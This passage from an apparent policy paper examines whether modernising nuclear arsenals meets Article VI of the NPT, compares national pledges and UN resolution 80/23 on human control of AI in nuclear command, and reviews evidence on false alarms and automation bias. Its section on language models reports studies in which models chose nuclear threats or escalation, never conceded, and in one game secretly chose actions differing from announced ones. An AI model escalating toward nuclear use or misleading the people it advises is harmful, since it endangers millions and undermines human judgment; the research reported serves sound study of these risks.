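Mattelaer and colleagues make a more careful case for giving non-proliferation priority. They argue that the treaty's drafters designed it primarily to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, "as its name suggests", and that its success depends on whether it still does so. According to Rauf, NATO members add that American nuclear protection removes allies' reason to build their own weapons. On this view, modernising the American arsenal helps to preserve the NPT, because allies who doubted that the arsenal worked might start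 to consider alternatives.

But the treaty's title does not cancel Article VI. Evans gives disarmament the same weight as non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states after the conference not to assume that others would keep their non-proliferation promises if disarmament made no progress. Mattelaer and colleagues partly accept this. They say that if disarmament remains unachievable, the non-nuclear-weapon states must gain a stronger voice to restore some balance. That might be good diplomacy, but it does not replace the duty to negotiate under Article VI.

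### Cuts made while modernising

At the Cold War peak, the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 70,000 nuclear weapons, according to Evans. Rauf puts the American and Russian total in 2026 at roughly 10,000. Both countries modernised their arsenals throughout the decline. The United States put its Trident II missile into service in 1990 and Russia its Topol-M in 1997, while both were retiring thousands of warheads.

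Modernisation may have made some agreements possible. In 2010 the Obama administration won Senate approval for New START partly by promising to spend heavily on renewing the American weapons complex. Senators who doubted the treaty could vote for a smaller arsenal because they expected the remaining weapons to work.

This is good evidence against the claim that renewing weapons necessarily defeats disarmament, but much weaker evidence that the nuclear-weapon states are complying today. Article VI requires them to "pursue" negotiations, which is a continuing duty, and a state cannot meet it in 2026 by having dismantled warheads in 1995. Joyner, who does not accept partial arms control as disarmament, would not count most of the cuts.

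Ford's account of the cuts raises another problem for the defence. If the cuts followed from an earlier easing of tension that let the superpowers "coast forward", as he put it, they are weaker evidence of how hard either government was trying. The more the nuclear-weapon states attribute the cuts to good fortune, the less credit they can claim for them.

A defender could reply that the cuts still show what the two governments were willing to do when conditions allowed. The cuts also make it harder to infer from a new missile alone that a government intends never to disarm. Judging whether the governments are making a similar effort now, after New START has expired, requires looking at their recent conduct.

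### The danger of old equipment

The fourth point concerns command systems more than weapons. A president may need to learn within minutes that an alarm was false, or to call back bombers already in the air. If an old communications link fails at that moment, millions of people could die. Commanders who expect to lose contact with their leaders also have a reason to act early or to ask for authority to act alone. These risks do nothing for disarmament, and the treaty's preamble calls on states to make every effort to avert nuclear war.

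Critics can accept all of that and still object that safety does not explain new capability. Yeaw said American modernisation was "primarily" for replacing old systems, which leaves room for other purposes. He also listed "effectiveness" alongside safety, security and reliability, and a more effective weapon may be no safer than the one it replaces. Safety also does not explain why a network can also send missiles new targets in minutes.

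The people who write the specification for a replacement can leave functions out, even though engineers cannot easily buy 1980s components and almost any replacement will be faster than the original. A government that justified modernisation on safety grounds could say which hazard each new function addresses. Some of these explanations would be secret, though probably not all.

As critics might add, a state could make its old systems less dangerous by taking weapons off high alert. But it would still need modern communications, since its government would want a dependable link to its forces even if they needed days to prepare a launch.

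### Costs and benefits by function

Whether AI belongs in the new systems depends a good deal on what it does there. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, starts by observing that machine learning is another way of programming computers, and that nuclear forces use computers everywhere. His examples range from deciding to launch, where he considers AI absurd, to completing words as an officer types a report, which troubles nobody. The serious proposals lie in between.

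| Function | Possible benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when parts will fail | Crews replace parts just before they break | Mistakes may cause only minor inconvenience |
| Planning before a war | Better flight paths for cruise missiles, with time to check them | Much greater if planners start choosing targets in real time |
| Early warning | Faster resolution of conflicting signals | More false signs of attack, or false confidence in them |
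| Recommending courses of action | More options for commanders | Far-reaching mistakes in matters of judgment that are hard to test |
| Controlling access to weapons | Continuous checks on staff, and recognition of people by their gait | Lin names none, and has people review what the system flags |
| Finding an adversary's submarines | Military advantage | A greater temptation to strike first |

Lin offers six tests for the risk of a particular use of AI. The risk is lower if mistakes would do little harm, industry already does something similar, people have time to review the output, they can check it against clear facts, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and independent safeguards can limit the worst failure. He does not think the tests can be combined into a single score, but a use makes more sense the more of them it passes.

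Using AI to predict when parts will fail passes nearly all of Lin's tests. Using it for early warning does badly, although Lin does not go through that use test by test. A mistake could start a nuclear war, officers have only minutes to review the output, and they may have no certain proof of an attack until warheads land. An early-warning system could still pass two of the tests if it kept the older software running alongside the new and gave officers a separate source of data.

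As an example of what could go wrong, Lin cites a false alarm in November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. He believes an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the tape as a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the same data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond the sensors to see that the warning was false.

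The uses of AI that Lin's tests favour, such as maintenance, do little to give a leader more time to decide. Early warning could give more time, but it is among the riskier uses. This makes AI harder to defend under Article VI.

### More time and smaller forces

AI could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes thirty minutes to arrive, detection and assessment take ten, and carrying out a launch order would take eight. The president then has twelve minutes to decide. Software that resolved conflicting signals four minutes sooner would increase this to sixteen, and the president could use the extra time to wait for a reading from another radar or to telephone the other side.

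Better communications might help more, because a leader who is confident that orders will still reach the surviving forces after an attack has less reason to launch before it lands. AI that reroutes messages around damage or detects intruders in the network could support that confidence without being used to assess whether an attack is under way.

The argument that AI could allow smaller nuclear forces is that governments would need fewer spares. Planners have to allow for missiles that fail. In a hypothetical case, a government that wants 100 working missiles needs 125 if it expects 80 per cent to work, but only 106 if better fault detection raises that figure to 95 per cent. Better protection and warning could also reduce the number needed if they helped more of the force survive an attack.

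All of these gains depend on how the government uses them. It could use the four minutes to make launch on warning work better, and it could keep all 125 missiles and have more of them ready to fire. Lin mentions that getting rid of missiles in silos would be a more direct remedy for mistaken launches, because a state without them would have no need to launch them on warning. He takes no position on whether the United States should do this, and the country is replacing its silo missiles with new ones.

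A defender of silo missiles could reply with another of Lin's examples. If AI and better sensors one day helped an adversary find submarines, a country that depended on submarines alone would be vulnerable. That is a fair reason for caution, but it also means progress in AI may push states towards larger and more varied forces.

A government could answer much of this scepticism by promising concessions once the new system has proved reliable. For example, it could tell the other parties that it would retire a stated number of spare warheads once the fault-detection software had worked well for five years, or that it would drop launch on warning once its new communications had passed their tests. Either offer would give the parties something to discuss in the negotiations that Article VI requires.

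## The case for treating human control as a disarmament measure

A government could also offer to limit what AI does in its nuclear command system if its rivals accept the same limit. Supporters of this approach need not decide whether modernisation breaches Article VI. They argue that agreed limits on AI in nuclear command are among the "effective measures" on which the article requires negotiations, and that states could negotiate them now, before any state agrees to give up warheads.

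### Who supports limits

Mexico has done the most to promote limits at the United Nations. In 1967 it proposed the list of specific disarmament measures that the superpowers kept out of Article VI. In October 2025 it presented the draft that became UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The General Assembly record of the draft lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors, and Bolivia and Brazil among those that joined later.

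All six original sponsors belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons, so they are unlikely to see human control as an alternative to abolition. Mexico told the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that total elimination was the only guarantee against nuclear risks, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Mexico did not mention Article VI when it introduced the draft, and the resolution does not name the NPT.

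The Arms Control Association comes closer to making the legal claim. Kimball, its director, said in July 2026 that the nuclear-weapon states must negotiate, "consistent with their NPT obligations", on reducing nuclear risk as well as on cutting arsenals. He considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. His proposals include:

- keeping AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority;
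- banning AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans, or new targets during a nuclear war;
- having nuclear-armed states report regularly on their use of AI to a standing group of government experts;
- moving away from postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation.

Kimball would start with a freeze on strategic launchers at their current numbers, partly because it could improve the atmosphere for talks that include AI. So even a strong supporter of limits on AI does not assume that they are the easiest thing to negotiate.

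The European Leadership Network has argued that the NPT can no longer ignore emerging technologies. That is a reason to put AI on the agenda of treaty meetings, but it falls short of a claim that Article VI requires talks on the technology.

### The pledges compared

The Arms Control Association has collected statements on human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, but none from Israel or North Korea. In the table, "informing" means the warning, assessment and advice that come before a decision, and "executing" means sending and carrying out the order.

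| Pledge | Key words | What it clearly covers |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper, August 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Informing and executing |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Executing |
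| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear |
| Indian foreign secretary, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
| Russian national report to the NPT, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| US national report to the NPT, 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing and executing |

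France's 2026 national report refers back to the 2022 paper. Pakistan has said that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions".

"The decision to use" leaves out the steps before and after the president's choice. Suppose one program produces the assessment that an attack is under way. Another gives the president a list of three strikes that omits the option of waiting. The president picks one, and a third program assigns missiles to targets and sends the order. The United States would have kept the promise that Biden made with Xi, because a person made the decision. It would probably have broken the 2022 promise, which also requires human control and involvement in the assessment, the drafting of options and the transmission of the order.

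However, much depends on the word "critical". A program that sorts satellite photographs for analysts helps inform a decision, but a government could say that the sorting is not critical. "Involvement" is also loose, since an officer who approves an assessment after looking at it for four seconds is involved in it.

In Section 1638, Congress wrote that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that people carry out the president's decision. The words the Arms Control Association quotes do not cover the advice the president receives. Because the section is a statute, it is harder for a later president to drop than a policy paper, but it is still a statement of policy, and the quoted words do not ban any particular system.

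The American wording has also changed. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report drops the reference to critical actions and promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. The new wording no longer exempts actions that aren't considered critical, but it may also weaken the promise, because a single person somewhere in the warning process might now be enough to satisfy it.

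The Chinese and Russian statements are harder to apply. The quoted passage of the Chinese white paper does not mention nuclear weapons, and a warning network may not count as a "relevant weapons system". China also says people must take "the ultimate responsibility", but a government could arguably meet that requirement by naming someone to answer for a machine's action afterwards. Russia's "decisive role" could cover every stage or only the last one, and the English wording comes from an unofficial machine translation.

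These differences matter because governments mostly want AI for the work that precedes a decision. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, reproduces Saltini's comparison of American, Chinese and Russian discussions of AI in nuclear command. All three cover early warning, decision support and targeting, and the Russian sources also mention support for planning retaliation. A promise limited to the decision would leave all of these uses unrestricted.

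### Resolution 80/23

In the nine-paragraph preamble, the Assembly first reaffirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them. It then recalls a paragraph from its 1978 special session on disarmament, in which it asked states to consider proposals for preventing nuclear war, by international agreement where possible.

In the third paragraph, the Assembly acknowledges that "effective, concrete and transparent measures" are urgently needed to make the use of nuclear weapons less likely until they are eliminated. It adds that risk reduction measures "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament". In the fourth, it notes that states are integrating AI into many military systems.

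The next two paragraphs describe how AI-driven decision-making could weaken human oversight, distort the information people act on and shorten the time they have to respond. The systems could also malfunction, be hacked, reflect biases in their training data or produce hallucinations, which are false outputs presented as fact.

The Assembly then takes note of what Biden and Xi affirmed and urges similar declarations. It also notes the French and British policy, quoting the words about "informing and executing". In the last preambular paragraph, it says that AI might help verify disarmament and AI applications related to nuclear weapons should contribute to "risk reduction in support of nuclear disarmament".

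Four operative paragraphs follow:

1. The Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until the weapons are eliminated.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice. The policies should also state that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States should report on their policies voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security".
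3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings, confidence-building measures and "other appropriate measures" to secure human control, and asks disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty parties to develop them.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in 2026.

The demand in paragraph 1 is broader than almost all the national pledges because it covers whole systems. However, the Assembly does not define control or oversight. Paragraph 2 is less demanding. A system that assessed an attack and drafted the options could satisfy the paragraph's last condition, since a person would still initiate the decision. If "nuclear-weapon States" has its NPT meaning there, the paragraph also leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

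Paragraph 3 is the closest to Article VI, because it asks states to work something out together. An NPT Review Conference is an obvious place to do this, though in 2026 the negotiators dropped the language on AI from the draft outcome. Even paragraph 3 does not call for a treaty. The resolution is not binding, and Mexico assured other delegations that it would create no new process and cost nothing. It is unclear whether the Assembly's 2026 session has adopted a successor.

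### The vote and the reasons

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan, the other nuclear-armed states, abstained.

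No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, although seven of the nine have promised human control. France and the United Kingdom voted against it even though it quotes their own policy.

Russia told the First Committee that separating AI in nuclear command from wider questions of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in the discussion. Russia called the resolution premature because governments do not yet agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means.

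Mennesson and Harjani, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, report the other governments' reasons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan said the resolution overlooked AI risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose about them.

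The complaint about benefits has some basis, because the only benefits the Assembly mentioned concern disarmament. But Australia, a close ally of the United States, also wanted a more balanced text and still voted for the resolution. Russia's point about definitions is stronger, because governments that disagree about what human control is can each claim to have it. That is also a reason to negotiate, though, and paragraph 3 asks states to develop common understandings of human control. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is less persuasive because, according to Kimball, the major nuclear-weapon states have not held sustained discussions on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

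On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom neither opposed this resolution nor abstained on it, so they seem to have objected specifically to the one on nuclear command. The United States also objected to the broader resolution, saying that it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). A year earlier, the United States had voted for a similar resolution.

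### The prohibition treaty's review conference

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021. Its parties held their first review conference in New York, which ended on 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. The Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026) puts attendance at 75 parties, 26 states that had signed but not ratified the treaty, and 46 observers.

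In their declaration, the parties warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their reference to early warning shows that they were concerned with the information behind a launch decision as well as the launch order. They also expressed alarm at the modernisation of arsenals and said that ending reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines was "imperative".

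Five days earlier, at a forum held by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto had warned that fast AI could leave people less time to deliberate and defuse a crisis. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged possible benefits, such as identifying threats more accurately. Mexico can therefore accept part of the Western criticism of its resolution and still want limits.

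### REAIM and the US political declaration

Governments have also discussed human control at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The Seoul summit's outcome document, the "Blueprint for Action", repeated the 2022 wording about "informing and executing" almost exactly. The United States, the United Kingdom and France, which had already accepted that wording in 2022, endorsed the document. Pakistan also endorsed it, going further than its own statement, which mentions only decisions on nuclear use.

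Kimball says the summits have achieved little on nuclear command partly because they cover so much else, from AI safety and innovation to autonomous weapons, that it gets limited attention. Kimball also cites the lack of American, Russian and Chinese support.

In 2023, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines. According to Kimball, the original draft contained the 2022 promise on nuclear weapons, but the current version does not. He does not explain the omission. He adds that diplomacy to promote the declaration's principles has stalled under the second Trump administration, which wants to adopt military AI faster.

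Neither REAIM nor the declaration gave the nuclear-armed states a forum to bargain with one another over their command systems, so taking part in either is weak evidence that a state is negotiating under Article VI.

### Does risk reduction count under Article VI?

Article VI requires the parties to negotiate on effective measures "relating to" an end to the nuclear arms race and to nuclear disarmament. A measure can relate to ending the arms race without removing a warhead. If two states are each adding AI to their nuclear targeting because the other is doing so, an agreement to keep AI out of targeting would end that part of the competition. An agreement that presidents will make the final decision would not end it, because the states were never competing to take that decision away from them.

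The promises made at the 2000 and 2010 review conferences offer some support for treating human control as a disarmament measure, because they cover the operational status and improvement of nuclear weapons as well as their number. Even if these promises do not settle the treaty's meaning, they make it hard to argue that Article VI covers only cuts in warheads.

Joyner, who takes a strict view of which measures count, would disagree, and some governments share part of his concern. In a comment on a different resolution in 2025, South Africa urged the First Committee to be cautious about agreements aimed at "restrictions and restraint rather than reduction". At the same meeting, France said that the prohibition treaty was not "an effective measure within the meaning of Article 6". A government that does not count a complete ban as an effective measure would find it awkward to claim credit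 for a commitment to human control. France could reply that a modest limit which nuclear-weapon states accept achieves more than a ban they reject.

Risk reduction can fall under Article VI even though the Assembly has said it is no substitute for disarmament, because a state can carry out part of a duty without carrying out all of it. Roscini's middle view seems the most workable, since he accepts arms control as a first step in an honest process towards disarmament. By that standard, a negotiated ban on AI in nuclear targeting could qualify if the parties meant to go further. A mere statement that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons probably would not, because it changes no country's forces.

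The United States, Russia and France have already included human control in their national reports on the NPT. They evidently consider it relevant to the treaty, though not necessarily to Article VI, since the reports also cover other parts of the treaty.

### Would safer arsenals become permanent?

Abolitionists can object that an arsenal the public believes to be safe is easier to keep. Karim reports that Laura Boldrini, an Italian member of parliament, told the forum in New York that governments are paying for nuclear systems designed to operate until 2085 and in some cases beyond 2100. A government that plans to keep its weapons that long has a strong reason to reassure people about the software. It might also present human control as progress on disarmament and postpone harder steps.

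Austria has also been impatient with small steps, telling the First Committee that the step-by-step approach to disarmament had been "stuck at the first step" for nearly two decades. Yet it was an original sponsor of resolution 80/23, which Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* called important. Many abolitionists evidently want both limits on AI and the elimination of nuclear weapons.

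The objection applies more to some limits on AI than to others. Requiring an officer to check every automated alert makes an arsenal safer to keep, while banning AI from choosing targets makes it less capable, so abolitionists have much less reason to fear the ban. Kimball's proposal to move away from prompt retaliation goes further, because it would change what the weapons are ready to do.

Refusing to discuss AI is also unlikely to bring elimination closer. Dangerous false alarms throughout the Cold War did not lead the nuclear-armed states to give up their weapons. The danger that governments will claim too much credit for an agreement on AI is more serious, but the sponsors could reduce it by writing a date for further disarmament talks into the agreement.

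### Are national pledges enough?

The nuclear-weapon states suggested by their votes that they would rather make their own promises than accept the Assembly's. Unilateral promises have some advantages, since a government can announce a policy in a day, word it to fit its own command system and keep the details secret. There is no treaty on AI in nuclear command, so for now these promises are the only protection of this kind.

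But a government can change its policy as quickly as it announced it, and the United States has already dropped the nuclear clause from its political declaration. The promises also differ too much for one government to know what another has ruled out. Some may require little sacrifice. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, so India gives up almost nothing by promising that humans will decide.

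A more basic problem is that Article VI requires states to pursue negotiations, and a state does not negotiate by describing its own policy. Biden and Xi at least affirmed human control jointly, but their statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The five nuclear-weapon states could begin talks from the 2022 wording, which three of them have already accepted. China and Russia would have to say whether they accept human control over informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, as well as making them. All five would have to agree on which actions are "critical" and how to check compliance. If one of them flatly refused a formal proposal for such talks, that would count against its good faith, whatever it had promised on its own.

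## Whether AI raises the risk of nuclear war or speeds an arms race

The case for urgent talks on AI in nuclear command is much stronger if AI makes nuclear war more likely, and the three camps disagree about whether it does. Those who call modernisation a breach of Article VI say AI makes an existing arms race worse. Defenders of modernisation say it can make warning and communications more reliable. Supporters of limits think AI is dangerous enough to need its own agreement.

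Nobody can measure the effect directly, because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a survey of 85 experts from around the world, a large majority of whom thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. Past false alarms and experiments give somewhat better evidence than informed opinion, though most of the experiments are small or artificial.

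### False and misread warnings

American warning computers reported a Soviet attack in November 1979 because of the training tape that Lin describes, and again in June 1980 because of a faulty computer chip. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. According to War on the Rocks, he found the number of missiles suspiciously low, and early-warning radars had not detected them.

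Petrov's first reason for doubting the alarm was his assumption that a country starting a nuclear war would launch far more than a handful of missiles. That assumption did not come from the sensors. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, makes the general point that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to recognise a genuine threat.

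Agahi also describes how AI could prevent false alarms. In 2024 the American arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

How much such tools would help depends on how rare real attacks are. As an invented example, suppose that 1 alert in 100,000 is a real attack, and that a system catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other alerts. The table shows the results over ten million alerts for this system and for a better one that wrongly flags a tenth as many.

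| | Original system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Harmless events flagged | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Chance that a flagged alert is real | About 1% | About 9% |

With the original system, 99 of roughly 10,100 flags are real. The better system spares the duty crews about 9,000 false alarms, but more than nine in ten of its flags are still wrong, even though it classifies 99.99 per cent of harmless events correctly. A manufacturer could therefore state its software's error rate accurately without showing that a government can safely act on the software's warnings.

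A second sensor can help more than better software. If a radar with the same error rates as the original system checked every flag, and the two made unrelated mistakes, both would flag about 98 real attacks and 10 harmless events. An event flagged by both would then be a real attack about 91 per cent of the time. This gain depends on the two checks staying independent, and the concern about adding radar data to FORGE is that they might not.

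The example also assumes that everyone knows how likely an attack is. No alert has yet turned out to be a nuclear attack, so 1 in 100,000 may be far too high for peacetime. In a severe crisis the figure might rise to 1 in 1,000, in which case about half of the original system's flags would be real. Officers would therefore interpret the same flag quite differently depending on what they believed about the other side.

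Those beliefs can be wrong, and software can reinforce them. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased output contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983.

Testing can show how often a system wrongly flags harmless events, which happen every day, but not how often it would catch a large nuclear attack.

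### Automation bias

Because most alerts are false, a good duty officer has to be willing to reject them repeatedly. Automation bias makes this harder. Petrov rejected his system's warning, but he had reason to suspect his equipment. Officers whose equipment has a better record might be slower to doubt it.

The best recent experiment on a military group had mixed results. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge by the shape of the wings and tail. In most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and how thoroughly they said its source had been tested. They compared the cadets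 with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent, including trials in which the AI was right. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the source had been thoroughly tested, which suggests that they were weighing the advice rather than just obeying it.

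This is encouraging because it suggests that military training can reduce automation bias, although the researchers say they cannot prove that training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and a picture of an aircraft is very different from a report of incoming missiles. The experiment also measured only the mistakes people make by following bad advice. It could not measure cases in which an operator does nothing because the system gives no alert.

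Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though some participants may have been confident in their first answer. In a warning centre, an officer with the same tendency might ignore software that correctly identified a false alarm. Kahn and colleagues give an example from 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

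Making the software more accurate may not solve the problem. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An officer whose warning tool has been right for ten years has little practice in overruling it.

In a much-discussed case from the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike on a school in Minab on 28 February killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites it as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. But Newsweek reported in November that the Pentagon had not released its findings, so it is not yet clear whether automation bias played a part.

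### What language models recommend

Automation bias does more harm when the advice is bad, so it matters what AI would advise in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises two studies of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the first, from 2024, most of the five models tested occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation, sometimes suddenly. The second, which tested twelve models in 2025, had similar results.

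In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

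No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

News coverage focused on another result, that 95 per cent of the games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. That figure may include games in which a model only made a threat, because Payne counted every move above a certain point on his scale, and threats of a larger nuclear strike rank above tactical use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the 95 per cent as threats.

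Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use with a different method. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of responses. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

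The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent), though some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

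Jensen and colleagues also asked the models about arms control. Two of them, GLM and Gemini, declined to cooperate with agreements about 70 per cent of the time. But when the researchers added "none of the above" as an option to a sample of these questions, the models proposed cooperation with conditions all 14 times they chose it. The fixed list of answers had probably made some models look more hostile to arms control than they were.

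The language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models to win a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and the opponent could not retaliate. In a version where the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English trials and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93 per cent of trials with English reasoning and 37 per cent with Japanese. Five other models launched in most trials in every language. The rules made launching the best move and did not mention civilians, so these rates are weak evidence of what models would advise in a real crisis, but a government would not want its advice to depend on the language of the analysis.

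Such results may not predict how a nuclear crisis would go. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about language models, whereas war games exist to study human judgment. They suggest that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat, and because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

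More detailed scenarios may also produce more restraint. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, describes hundreds of simulation runs of crises such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. The model had material on doctrine and history and had to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when one side was about to lose a regional war, but their use usually stayed limited. Keay sees such simulations as a way for people to test their assumptions before a crisis.

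Few studies compare AI models with people. Jensen and colleagues cite one by Lamparth and others in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated war between the United States and China that included no nuclear options. People are not always restrained either. Schwartz and Horowitz report a set of war games with officers, officials and academics in which some teams could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of those teams launched a nuclear attack.

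These studies do not show that AI would start a nuclear war, and newer models have replaced most of the ones they tested. Their most useful finding is that a model might give different advice if asked the same question again, which a president who saw only one answer would not know. How much this matters depends on whether any nuclear command uses language models to draft options, which outsiders do not know. Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that militaries already use such models to support decisions.

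### Less time to decide

Payne's games also suggest that deadlines change the advice. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of each deadline from that of the scenario it belonged to. A deadline in a game also differs from a president's last few minutes before missiles land. But the result suggests that a test in calm conditions can make a model look safer than it is.

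Many critics of military AI, including Kimball (2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*), worry that it will leave people less time to make decisions. Retired general Jack Shanahan says that the greatest risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, rather than from AI with authority over the weapons (Shanahan, 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*).

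AI is more likely to shorten the time available to leaders by speeding up the conventional war that comes before any nuclear use, since AI does not shorten missile flight times. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in an American army corps used the Maven system to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the Iraq war. If AI let both sides find and strike targets much faster, a leader might face defeat within days, before diplomats could arrange a ceasefire. Keay's simulations suggest that nuclear use is most likely at that point.

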